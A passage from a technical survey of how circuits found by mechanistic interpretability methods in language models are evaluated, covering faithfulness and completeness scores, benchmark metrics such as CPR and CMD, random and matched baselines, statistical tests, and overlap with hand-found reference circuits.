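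Their main experiment allowed any clean prompt to be paired with any corrupted prompt. For IOI, the divergence averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64. They justify this pairing by arguing that the published explanation of the circuit doesn't depend on the place or object in the sentence, so changing those shouldn't matter.

However, these large values are doubtful. In two of the ten worst cases listed, the circuit's most likely next word is the right name, which the model also strongly favours. A divergence above 13 is almost impossible in such cases, so either the divergences or the listed predictions must be wrong.

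Results from a second experiment, which kept the original pairing of clean and corrupted prompts, are more consistent:

| Circuit | Mean KL | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than (completing a year) | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The IOI circuit's output is usually close to the model's but occasionally far from it. In one of the worst cases, the prompt describes Jacob giving someone a necklace. The model correctly predicts "Stephen", while the circuit predicts "Jacob" with near-certainty. The greater-than circuit has no comparable failures. Even on its ten worst prompts, its most likely answers are all acceptable years.

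Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also found a pattern in the IOI failures: the circuit did especially badly when the object was a kiss or a necklace. They suggest that some components outside the circuit become active only in romantic contexts. This is a guess, since they did not look for those components, and basketballs are also among the worst cases. The data set has only eight objects, so we can't tell how many others would cause trouble.

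A high percentile of the results is easier to bound than the maximum. By one calculation, the 99.5th percentile of results from 1,049 independently drawn prompt pairs has a 95% probability of being at least as high as the true 99th percentile. This does not limit how high the results can be for the remaining 1% of prompt pairs.

### Completeness and the backup heads

A circuit can score well on all these measures and still omit parts that the model uses. Wang and colleagues test for this by removing the same components from the circuit and from the full model. In their definition, a circuit C is complete if, for every subset K of its components, the quantity

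|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

is small, where M is the full model and F is the average logit difference. When K is empty, this is the ordinary test of faithfulness. When K is the whole circuit, it compares an empty circuit with the complement.

In the earlier toy model, removing P from both the model and a circuit that contains only P shows that the circuit is missing a pathway, because only the model can still use Q.

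A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so no one tests them all. Wang and colleagues tested whole types of head, random sets, and sets chosen by a search to maximize the gap between the circuit and the model. Yu and colleagues consider random subsets an unreliable approximation and use a simpler test, in which they remove the entire circuit and measure the accuracy of the rest of the model. If the circuit is complete, the rest of the model should do no better than chance, and DiscoGP trains for this result.

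Backup heads complicate this second test because they take over much of the name movers' work when the name movers are removed. A circuit without the backups might therefore contain nearly everything the intact model uses, while its complement still does the task well. Whether that circuit is incomplete depends on whether "everything the model uses" includes parts it uses only when other parts are removed.

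Compensation also distorts the scores of individual parts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how much the logit difference fell when they patched each group of heads in the IOI circuit. The backup name movers scored 0.74 and the regular name movers only 0.14, because other heads made up for the loss of the regular ones. When the researchers held samples of later components at their clean values to prevent this compensation, the regular name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. The backups also seem to do some work in the undamaged model, since patching them alone reduced its performance.

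The complement can also fail at the task for reasons unrelated to the circuit's completeness. GPT-2 small cannot do the IOI task without most of its MLP blocks, so if a circuit included those blocks but only half the relevant heads, its complement would perform at chance and the circuit would pass the test despite large gaps. A low complement score is more convincing if the complement can still do other tasks.

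If the complement still works, a researcher can search it for a second circuit. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* describes deleting the circuit found in each of four models and running the same search on the remaining graph, which found no strong replacement. This is evidence against a backup, although a search algorithm that misses redundant pathways the first time might miss them again.

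### Scoring a whole range of sizes

The scores so far apply to one circuit, but most search methods rank all the edges and leave the size open. The most widely used standard for comparing such methods is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe its procedure. Each method supplies nine circuits, which contain from 0.1% to 50% of the model's edges. The benchmark computes the normalised score f for each, using values from a corrupted prompt in the complement, and plots f against k, the proportion of edges kept. It then measures two areas:

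CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and a perfect score of 1, and lower is better. If a method's circuits scored 0.5 at half the sizes and 1.5 at the other half, its CPR would be 1, the same as for circuits that matched the model at every size. Its CMD would be 0.5 instead of 0.

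CPR is therefore higher for circuits that outperform the model. One version of EAP-IG has a CPR of 3.20 on the IOI task in the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, so its circuits favoured the right name about three times as strongly as the model did. Arad and colleagues suggest using CPR to find components that help with a task, and CMD to explain everything the model does, including behaviour that lowers its performance. CMD is the better measure of whether a circuit is faithful.

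The same version of EAP-IG has a CMD of 0.04 on the same task and model. The two scores must describe different sets of circuits, because if faithfulness averages 3.20, its average distance from 1 is at least 2.2. This would happen if CPR uses the edges with the highest positive scores and CMD uses those with the largest absolute scores.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises methods for correctly finding components that work against the right answer. These components have large scores, so they enter the circuit early and lower f. The objection has some merit for small circuits, which may include the opposing components before the helpful ones that balance them. But a circuit that left out the opposing components altogether would not behave like the model. In contrast to the 2025 paper, Arora, Wu and colleagues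 (2026) report only CMD for their method on MIB in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*.

The latest official standings come from the shared task that Arad and colleagues organised, a public competition in which three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods. Nikankin and colleagues did especially well on CMD by discarding edges whose scores changed sign between samples of the training data. Mondorf and colleagues had the strongest CPR results with an ensemble that averages the scores from several existing methods. Two of the settings on which both teams competed give an idea of the differences:

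| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small: CMD | IOI, GPT-2 small: CPR | Multiple choice, Qwen 2.5: CMD | Multiple choice, Qwen 2.5: CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.08 | 1.16 |
| Nikankin and colleagues | 0.02 | 1.89 | 0.08 | 1.04 |
| Mondorf and colleagues (hybrid) | 0.03 | 2.43 | 0.04 | 1.19 |

Random circuits have a CMD of about 0.75, so all three methods are far better than chance. The ranking is incomplete because Mondorf and colleagues entered results for only three of the eleven combinations of model and task. No method is best for every combination. On multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, Nikankin and colleagues' approach had a CMD of 0.45, much worse than plain EAP's 0.09.

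More recently, Vaidyanathan and colleagues reported that a single run of their method, JuntaLearner, had a better CMD than the circuits released with *Matryoshka attribution*. They used MIB's public test prompts, while the official standings use private ones, so the results can't be combined into one ranking.

Both areas give little weight to small circuits. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the step from 1% to 2% of the components counts as much as the step from 50% to 51%, where almost any ranking has already recovered the behaviour. A method whose circuits failed completely below 2% of the edges and matched the model perfectly above that would have a CMD of about 0.02, equal to the best result for GPT-2 small. In that model, 2% is about 650 edges, while the ACDC circuit for completing years has 68. A method can therefore have a near-perfect CMD and still fail at the sizes people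 can study by hand. Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose using the circuit recognition score instead, which measures the area on a logarithmic scale of size and so gives more weight to small circuits.

Other researchers set a faithfulness threshold instead of computing an area, and choose the smallest circuit that reaches it. The threshold is usually 85%, as in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* and *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*. Because the threshold mostly determines the faithfulness score, the informative result is the circuit's size. In the animacy study, Qwen 3 needed 1.74% of its edges and the other three models between 7% and 13%.

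However, the size depends heavily on the search method. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, the smallest circuits to reach 85% on the IOI task had 6,498 edges with EAP-IG and about 260 with Edge Pruning. So 6,498 edges is an upper limit on what the task needs, and probably a loose one. The rule also sets no maximum score. The Edge Pruning circuits, chosen for their scores under resample ablation, scored 149% under mean ablation.

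### Scores for attribution graphs

Circuits built from learned features need different scores. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which trace how a model arrived at its output on a single prompt. Its researchers train a separate network to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP blocks, using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The reproduction is never exact, so the graph also includes error nodes for what the features failed to reproduce at each layer and token position.

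With the error nodes included and the attention patterns held fixed, the graph reproduces the model's output on that prompt exactly, so a normal faithfulness score for the full graph would always be perfect. Anthropic's two scores instead measure how much of the explanation depends on error nodes. Both start by rescaling the edges into each node so that their strengths, ignoring sign, add up to 1.

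The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to input tokens rather than error nodes. The completeness score is more lenient. It averages the share of each node's direct input that comes from features or tokens, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output.

In an example graph, the output gets 90% of its input from one feature and 10% from an error node, while the feature gets 80% from the tokens and 20% from another error node. The replacement score is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. For the completeness score, the output has a weight of 1 and the feature a weight of 0.9, which gives (1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8) / 1.9, or 85%. The gap can widen in longer chains, because errors at every step reduce the replacement score, while the completeness score is a weighted average of how much of each step is explained.

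This kind of completeness is very different from Wang and colleagues' criterion, which involves removing parts of a circuit. Neither of Anthropic's scores requires an ablation, so a high value doesn't guarantee that changing a feature will change the model's output as the graph predicts. A high value also doesn't rule out features that skip steps in the model's own computation. The scores don't cover how the model computes its attention patterns, because the graph treats those patterns as fixed.

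Arora and colleagues avoid the reconstruction problem by tracing circuits through the model's own MLP neurons. The neurons' contributions add up exactly to the MLP block's output, so there is no remainder to put in an error node. They found that a circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control the model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement.

### Combining several scores

Since every score leaves something out, some researchers report several. CircuitKIT runs six tests on each circuit:

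| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Causal patching | Normalised score with corrupted values in the complement |
| Ablation | Normalised score with zeros or averages in the complement |
| Stability | Overlap, and agreement in ranking, between circuits found from different samples of prompts |
| Robustness | Score on altered prompts divided by the score on the originals |
| Baseline comparison | Circuit's output compared with that of random or weight-based selections of equal size |
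| Generalisation | Score on a related task divided by the score on the original task |

None of the six measures involves removing the circuit from the intact model, so a researcher who uses CircuitKIT still needs a separate test of completeness. Some of the measures can also give a weak circuit a high score. For example, a circuit that recovers 20% of the behaviour on both the original and the related task gets a perfect generalisation ratio of 1. Seth and colleagues treat that ratio as invalid only when the score on the original task is negative or close to zero.

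The comparison with random circuits has a similar weakness, because the library expresses the difference in standard deviations. If random circuits score around 0% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, a circuit that recovers only 10% of the model's behaviour is still five standard deviations better than chance.

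## Choosing a baseline to beat

How good a faithfulness score is depends on what else could score as well, so researchers compare circuits with several baselines. These range from a circuit with no edges to one found by running the same search on a model that never learned the task. Beating a harder baseline rules out more alternative explanations for the score.

### Empty and random circuits

The weakest baseline is the empty circuit. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses the empty circuit's output as the zero point of its faithfulness score, so any positive score beats this baseline. A positive score shows only that the circuit's components contribute to the task, as many arbitrary sets of components would. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that random circuits scored about 0.1 to 0.2 on the multiple-choice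 benchmarks MMLU and ARC Challenge, so a circuit that scores 0.15 there beats the empty circuit but is within the range of random circuits.

Random edge sets of equal size are a harder baseline. Bayat Makou and colleagues drew 100 such sets for each of their 75 Pythia circuits, and every circuit beat all 100. A random set would have a 1 in 101 chance of beating 100 others, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

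But the random sets had almost no chance of working, because Bayat Makou and colleagues sampled edges uniformly from the whole graph without requiring them to connect. Copying a word takes a chain of at least three edges, from the input through two heads to the output. In the largest model, where the circuits keep about 2.8% of the edges, a random set of that size would contain any particular three-edge chain about once in 46,000 draws. Even deliberately chosen edges can fail at these sizes. In the larger models, EAP-IG circuits as small as the ACDC ones recovered only 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that EAP-IG ranks edges independently, so the ones it keeps may not connect.

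The comparison is also unequal because ACDC searched for its circuit, while the random sets involved no search. Suppose a researcher draws 10,000 random edge sets, keeps the one with the best score, and compares it with 100 new ones. If scores carry over to the test prompts, the chosen set will beat all 100 about 99% of the time, because 10,000 of the 10,100 sets were in the first draw. This would happen in any model where random sets differ in score, whether or not the model has a distinct mechanism for the task. Beating random sets therefore shows only that searching worked better than not searching.

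Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, make the random circuits more competitive by building each one from random walks between input and output, so that every edge lies on a complete path. They also try random circuits much larger than the candidate. The null hypothesis of their sufficiency test is that the candidate is more faithful than at most 90% of random circuits. To reject it at the 5% level, they require the candidate to beat at least 96 of 100 randomly drawn circuits. The hand-found circuits for IOI and for completing years passed even against random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. The circuits for docstrings and for induction (continuing a repeated sequence) passed against random circuits with 30% of the edges.

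A random circuit with 90% of the model's edges may still lack something essential. Shi and colleagues reason that if the candidate contains exactly what the model needs, a random circuit should match it only by including the whole candidate. A random circuit of that size would nearly always miss some of the IOI circuit's roughly 960 edges, but would often include all of the induction circuit's half-dozen. The candidate's size therefore partly determines how large a random circuit it can beat.

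Hsu and colleagues ran the same kind of test on circuits from their own search method. They describe these as "80% more faithful" than random circuits of up to about 60% of the model's size, meaning that each circuit was more faithful than 80% of the random ones, not that its score was 80% higher. They repeated the sampling only ten times. If that means ten random circuits per size, even beating all ten would not establish the 80% figure at the 5% level, because a circuit with an 80% chance of beating each one would beat all ten about 11% of the time. Circuits found by hand were a harder baseline in the same study and outscored the automatically found circuits of the same size.

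Random circuits can also serve as a baseline for removal. Shi and colleagues found that removing any of the four circuits did significantly more damage than removing equally large random circuits drawn from the rest of the model. When they drew the random circuits from the whole model instead, removing the docstring circuit no longer did significantly more damage. For IOI and completing years, removing the circuit by resample ablation did more damage than removing the entire model. This can happen if the remaining components favour a wrong answer, since a fully corrupted model favours no answer. The pattern disappeared under zero ablation, and Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit by.

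### Matching the type of component

A random set of the right size can still have the wrong composition. In Llama 3.2 3B, MLP blocks are about 4% of the components but make up as much as 41% of the circuits that Li and Subramani study in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. A random set would consist almost entirely of attention heads. Losing a whole MLP block probably harms a model more than losing one head, so the circuit would look important just because it contains more MLP blocks.

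Li and Subramani therefore compare each circuit with a capacity-matched control, a random set from outside the circuit with the same number of heads and the same number of MLP blocks. They zero the circuit and the control in turn and calculate

necessity = (accuracy without the control − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

Suppose the intact model scores 90%, but 63% with the control components removed and 18% with the circuit removed. The circuit's necessity is (63 − 18) / 90, or 0.5. Without a control for comparison, the researcher would have divided the full 72-point drop by 90 and reported 0.8. The extra 0.3 reflects damage that removing any similar set of components would do.

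Li and Subramani applied this to six tasks in five models of two to four billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the top-scoring 10% of components, then built the circuit from those that made the top 10% for at least half the prompts. Necessity averaged 0.56 for circuits found with EAP-IG but 0.11 for circuits found with relevance patching (RelP), a related method that replaces the gradient with a signal designed to preserve total credit as it passes back through the layers. Mean ablation gave similar averages, 0.59 and 0.14.

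Necessity can be low because the circuit hardly matters, or because removing either the circuit or the control destroys the model's accuracy. For a model that starts at 90% accuracy, necessity is 0.11 if accuracy is 90% without the control and 80% without the circuit, and also if it is 10% without the control and 0% without the circuit. Researchers should therefore report the separate accuracies too. The task can also limit the score. Necessity was low for evaluating true-or-false expressions, but Gemma 2 2B scored only 64% on these when intact. If the damaged model still answered "true" or "false" at random, it would score about 50%, and necessity could not exceed about 0.22.

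Matching is difficult when a circuit contains most of the model's components of one type. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks, and MLP blocks make up over 90% of the components in its EAP-IG circuits. A circuit with a tenth of the model's components would therefore contain around 22 MLP blocks, leaving about four, too few for a control with the same composition. A control that used attention heads in place of the missing blocks would probably do less damage, which would inflate the circuit's measured necessity.

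Matching by type also does not control for depth, even though an early component can affect far more of the computation than a late one. Gao and Gao avoided this problem by drawing random heads from the same layers as the heads they tested.

Other edges that the search ranked highly make an even harder baseline to beat. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* compares removing the 20 top-ranked edges with removing 20 edges from ranks 21 to 200, using both the most damaging of 100 random samples and the most damaging block of consecutive ranks. In every model, removing the top 20 did more damage than either alternative. This is better evidence than beating edges from anywhere in the model, because the same search ranked all these edges highly. But it tests only the top of the ranking, and the study's circuit for GPT-2 small has more than 2,000 edges.

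### Testing a circuit against an ideal

Shi and colleagues also designed three tests that compare a circuit with what an ideal circuit would do. Each test's null hypothesis is that the circuit meets the ideal, and the circuit fails if the data contradict this.

The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model are equally likely to outperform each other on a prompt. The null hypothesis is that the circuit outperforms the model on 40% to 60% of prompts. Shi and colleagues count the prompts on which it does, and calculate how likely a count at least that far from half would be if the true rate were 60%. If such a count would be very unlikely, the circuit fails.

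This test ignores how far the circuit's logit difference is from the model's on each prompt. A circuit that was 0.01 too low on every prompt would fail, while one that was 3 too high on half the prompts and 3 too low on the rest would pass.

The independence test checks whether the complement retains any information about the task. The null hypothesis is that the circuit performs all of the task's computation, so the complement's score on a prompt should be unrelated to the full model's score on it. Shi and colleagues measure the relationship with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which detects both linear and nonlinear relationships. They then shuffle the model's scores among the prompts many times, recalculating the criterion each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a stronger relationship than the real data. With enough prompts, a circuit can fail because of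 a very weak relationship. The complement and the model may also both score higher on some prompts because those prompts are easier, even if the complement can't do the task.

The minimality test looks for unnecessary edges, which requires knowing how much the score changes when a researcher removes an edge that doesn't matter. Shi and colleagues estimate this in four steps:

1. Add a random path from input to output to the circuit, with at least one new edge.
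2. Remove one of the new edges and record the average change in score.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times, or 10,000 times for the two GPT-2 circuits, to build a reference distribution.
4. Remove each of the circuit's own edges in turn and compare the change with that distribution.

The null hypothesis for each edge is that removing it changes the score more than at least 90% of the reference removals do. Rejecting this for any edge means the circuit isn't minimal. Testing many edges would produce some false alarms, so Shi and colleagues divide the 5% significance level by the number of edges. For IOI, the resulting level is about 0.005% per edge.

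The tests covered six circuits. Two are synthetic and come from small transformers that a program called Tracr compiled from code, so the correct circuit is known. Researchers discovered the other four in trained models. The percentages show how often the circuit outperformed the model.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, proportion of x's in a sequence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
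| Tracr, reversing a sequence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, two-layer model | Fail (3%) | Pass | Pass |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | Fail (24%) | Fail | Fail |
| Completing a year, GPT-2 small | Fail (7%) | Fail | Fail |
| Docstring, four-layer model | Fail (10%) | Fail | Unclear |

The synthetic circuits pass the equivalence test by design because their output is identical to the model's. The docstring result is unclear because Shi and colleagues list the circuit as minimal in their main results but report in their appendix that it fails and that fewer than half its edges stand out from the reference distribution.

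One unnecessary edge out of 960 is enough to fail the minimality test, so a failure can be minor. The two GPT-2 circuits failed more seriously, since Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the IOI circuit and about half from the year-completion circuit with little effect on faithfulness. The equivalence result for IOI also depends on the set-up. The circuit beat the model on only 24% of prompts in this equivalence test, but on most prompts in the set-up that Miller and colleagues considered closest to the original claim.

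Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal, and a small or noisy set of prompts makes it easier to pass. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a flawed circuit would pass. The induction circuit passed the independence test with a p-value of 0.67, but on a data set of only 40 sequences. In the comparisons with random circuits, too little data makes it harder for a circuit to pass.

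### Running the search where there is nothing to find

None of these baselines shows what the search would return if the model had no mechanism for the task. Running the same search with the same settings on a network that can't have such a mechanism tests this directly.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes this for interpretability methods in general. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and a standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions shown. The equivalent for a neural network is to analyse the trained network and then B copies with randomised weights. If r of the copies score at least as high as the trained network, the p-value is

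p = (r + 1) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies and no matches, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05. A single match raises it to 0.095.

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) recounts a precedent from outside circuit research. In 2018, researchers tested methods that highlight the parts of an image a classifier relies on. They randomised the classifier's weights, or trained it on random labels, and checked whether the highlighted areas changed. Only two of the methods fully passed.

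Masking provides a more worrying precedent for circuits. By 2022, researchers working mainly on image classifiers had found subnetworks that performed well inside networks with random, untrained weights. *Towards Interpreting Language Models* (2024) mentions this work. The researchers changed no weights and only chose which ones to keep. That choice is itself a form of training, because a network with a million weights has 2 to the power of a million possible masks, and some of them will keep a combination of random weights that performs the task.

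This matters most for methods that mask individual weights, as DiscoGP does. Its circuit is 100% accurate on IOI, but that alone can't show that GPT-2 small used that circuit, because the search might have assembled part of the solution. Methods that mask only edges have far less freedom, since GPT-2 small has thousands of times as many weights as edges. Running the same search on a randomised copy of the model could show how much of a circuit's score comes from this freedom.

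As of late 2026, no published study seems to have run a circuit search such as ACDC, EAP-IG or Edge Pruning on an untrained language model or with shuffled labels. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates its test on probing, in which a simple classifier is trained to predict information from a model's activations, rather than on circuits. It also cites work on toy networks that found many incompatible circuits even when the weights were random.

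The nearest result comes from *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, which tracks the circuits of OLMo 2, a one-billion-parameter model, through training. Circuits for different prompts of the same task shared the most components within the first 32 billion tokens, but the model's accuracy was around chance for most of training. The circuits therefore seem to have been most consistent before the model could do the tasks, which suggests that consistency alone is poor evidence of a mechanism.

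Another control is to shuffle the labels. For IOI, a researcher could pick one of the two names at random as the "right" answer to each prompt and rerun the search. No rule connects the prompts to these answers, so a high score on the search prompts would show how far the method can fit noise. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a study of whether models can explain their own answers, uses shuffled labels to check whether its fitting procedure alone produces the effect. A related control is to search for a circuit for a consistent but meaningless task.

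Normalised faithfulness is a poor score for an untrained model, whose logit difference is close to zero on both clean and corrupted prompts, because it would divide by a number close to zero. KL divergence is too lenient, because the model's output hardly depends on the prompt and even an empty circuit may match it closely. Accuracy avoids both problems. If a search can build a circuit that picks the right name in an untrained model, then the same accuracy in a trained model is weak evidence about how that model does the task.

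## Comparing a circuit with one already known

Researchers can also compare a new circuit with a reference circuit that they already have reason to trust. For example, they can count how many edges of a newly found IOI circuit also appear in the one that Wang and colleagues found by hand. This overlap is easy to measure, but its meaning depends on how good the reference is and on whether the same kind of ablation produced both circuits.

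### Counting shared edges

Conmy and colleagues treat the comparison as a classification problem. Every edge in the model either belongs to the reference or doesn't, and the search has to tell which. Three rates describe how well it does:

precision = shared edges / edges in the new circuit

recall = shared edges / edges in the reference

false positive rate = edges only in the new circuit / edges of the model outside the reference

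On the Greater-Than task (completing a year), ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which belong to the 262-edge circuit found by hand. Precision is therefore 100% and recall is 26%.

A looser threshold keeps more edges, which usually raises recall and lowers precision. Conmy and colleagues therefore ran each search at many thresholds and plotted recall against the false positive rate, giving a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the results across thresholds in one number. A perfect search scores 1 and a random ranking scores about 0.5. They drew the curve between measured points as low as those points allow, so a poor search can score well below 0.5.

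They compared ACDC with two older pruning methods: Subnetwork Probing, which learns a mask over the model's components, and Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP), which ranks components by a gradient estimate. These are the areas when each search tried to minimise KL divergence under resample ablation:

| Reference | ACDC | Subnetwork Probing | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
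| IOI | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Greater-Than | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.69 |

ACDC's lead depends on the metric it optimises. Its area under the ROC curve fell to 0.59 on IOI and 0.46 on Greater-Than when it optimised each task's own metric instead of KL divergence.

A point on the ROC curve can look excellent even when most of the edges found are wrong, because so few edges belong to the reference. Conmy and colleagues count 1,041 of GPT-2 small's 32,923 edges in the IOI reference. (Both totals are slightly higher than those given earlier, apparently because this count adds three edges inside each head.) A search that finds 80% of the reference edges with a false positive rate of 3% returns 833 correct edges and 956 wrong ones, so its precision is 47%. Hanna and colleagues plot precision against recall, which makes the problem visible.

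Overlap (IoU) is the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either circuit. In the example it is 833 / 1,997, or 0.42. Because IoU is symmetric between the two circuits, it can't distinguish missing edges from wrong ones. A circuit with half the reference's edges and nothing else has an IoU of 0.5, and so does a circuit with all of them plus an equal number of wrong ones. IoU also can't exceed the size of the smaller circuit divided by that of the larger, which is why ACDC's 68 correct edges have an IoU of only 0.26.

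### Overlap by chance

Two circuits will share some edges by luck. Suppose two random circuits keep fractions p and q of a model's edges. Any given edge is in both with probability pq, and in at least one with probability p + q − pq. The expected overlap is therefore about

IoU ≈ pq / (p + q − pq)

The IOI reference keeps 3.2% of the edges. A random circuit of the same size would share about 33 edges with it, for an IoU of 0.016. Chance overlap is much higher for nodes, since circuits contain a larger share of the nodes than of the edges. The IOI circuit has 26 of 144 heads, and a random set of 26 would have an IoU with it of about 0.10. If two circuits each kept half the nodes, chance alone would give an IoU of 0.33.

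Hanna and colleagues use the hypergeometric distribution to test whether an overlap exceeds chance. If the model has N components and the two circuits have n and K of them, the probability of exactly k shared components is

P(k) = C(K, k) × C(N − K, n − k) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Adding the probabilities for the observed k and every higher value gives the p-value. With so many edges, this test is easy to pass. For two circuits the size of the IOI reference, about 48 shared edges would be significant at the 1% level, which is an IoU of only 0.024.

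Circuits for unrelated tasks provide a stricter baseline than random circuits. Across nine tasks in GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that the edge overlap between circuits for different tasks was often 0.05 to 0.15. Two random circuits of 1,000 edges each would overlap by only about 0.016. Some edges, such as the one from the input to the first MLP block, are important for many tasks and so appear in many circuits. A new IOI circuit that overlaps the reference by 0.10 would easily pass the hypergeometric test, yet it might resemble the reference no more than a circuit for subject-verb agreement does.

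### Where reference circuits come from

Circuits found by hand are the least certain to be correct, especially in their individual edges. Conmy and colleagues had to turn published descriptions into lists of edges. For IOI, they connected every head of one type to every head of another wherever the published diagram linked the two types. For Greater-Than, a literal reading would have made edges into the queries of certain heads more than half the circuit, so they kept only the query edges from early MLP blocks. The docstring circuit's edges were partly conjecture because Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak, who found the circuit, had no software for testing single edges. Unsurprisingly, Shi and colleagues could remove about a fifth of the IOI circuit's edges and half of the Greater-Than circuit's with little effect. Conmy and colleagues warn that these reference circuits probably contain unnecessary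 edges and omit important ones.

Compiled models avoid this doubt because they are built to run a known algorithm. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) translates short programs into transformer weights. A step that works on each token separately becomes an MLP block, and a step that moves information between positions becomes an attention head. Every variable gets its own directions in the residual stream, so variables don't interfere with each other. But compiled models differ from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, *InterpBench*, 2024), so a circuit search that works on them may fail on an ordinary model.

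Gupta and colleagues therefore train small transformers to contain a chosen circuit. Their benchmark has 86 of them, of which 85 implement Tracr programs and one a simplified version of IOI. Training imposes three requirements:

- The model gives the right answer.
- If the value of a circuit component is swapped for its value on another input, the output changes just as it would in the original program after the same swap.
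- If a component outside the circuit is swapped in this way, the answer stays the same.

Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main models until they met the last two requirements on every validation example. The resulting weights look much more like those of an ordinary trained model than Tracr's do.

This guarantee holds only for the kind of replacement used in training. A component outside the circuit may still add a constant that later components depend on, and only zero ablation removes that constant. Gupta and colleagues found that zeroing components outside the circuit affected the output.

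The guarantee also covers components rather than edges. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, found that keeping only the listed edges can cut off contributions that the circuit's components make elsewhere in the model. To reproduce the benchmark's own results, they had to keep every outgoing edge of each component, which expanded one reference circuit from 30 edges to 587. A search that returned exactly those 587 edges would have a precision of 5% against the original list.

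InterpBench models are tiny, and each does a single task. Gupta and colleagues argue that the benchmark is still useful as a minimum standard, since a method that fails on it won't give faithful results on large models. But a gradient-based method might fail on it for a reason that doesn't apply elsewhere. Gupta and colleagues found that EAP did poorly on the benchmark, but also that the gradients in these models are unusually small, possibly because the models were trained to perfect scores. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, EAP's circuits reproduced on average 26% of one InterpBench model's answers, but 90% of GPT-2 small's answers on IOI.

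### An edge that depends on the ablation

Knowing the algorithm still doesn't settle which edges belong in the circuit. Miller and colleagues show this with X-Proportion, a Tracr model that reports what share of the tokens so far are x. For the input y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4. An MLP block marks each x with a 1 and every other token with a 0, and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks up to the current position. The model's other head and other MLP block do nothing. With whole components as nodes, four edges remain:

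| Edge | What the model uses it for |
|---|---|
| Input to MLP block | Which token is at each position |
| MLP block to head | The 1s and 0s |
| Input to head | The positions of the tokens |
| Head to output | The average |

The head uses its edge from the input only for position information, which determines the tokens it averages. This information is the same for every input, since the third token is always third. Resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy, so cutting the edge changes nothing and a search will drop it. Zero ablation deletes the information, and the head stops working properly. The correct circuit therefore has four edges under zero ablation and three under resample ablation. If the four-edge circuit is the reference, the correct three-edge circuit has a recall of only 75%.

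Conmy and colleagues included this edge in their reference but searched by resampling. ACDC scored poorly because of this mismatch, not because of its search method. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.68 for X-Proportion and 0.20 for a second Tracr model, which reverses a sequence. When they searched with zero ablation instead, ACDC scored a perfect 1 on both. Miller and colleagues kept resampling but limited the reference to the edges it requires. ACDC then recovered both circuits perfectly, as did Subnetwork Probing and HISP, which they had adapted to score edges instead of nodes.

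The same mismatch can arise with references for real language models. DiscoGP searches under zero ablation, so its IOI circuit needs edges for predicting that a name comes next. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, so their circuit could leave those edges out. A comparison of the two would count the extra edges as errors.

### When overlap and faithfulness disagree

Hanna and colleagues argue that measuring overlap with a known circuit can't replace measuring faithfulness, even when the known circuit is a good reference. In their tests, the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-found IOI circuit had a normalised faithfulness of 0%. The equivalent circuit for Greater-Than reached 51%.

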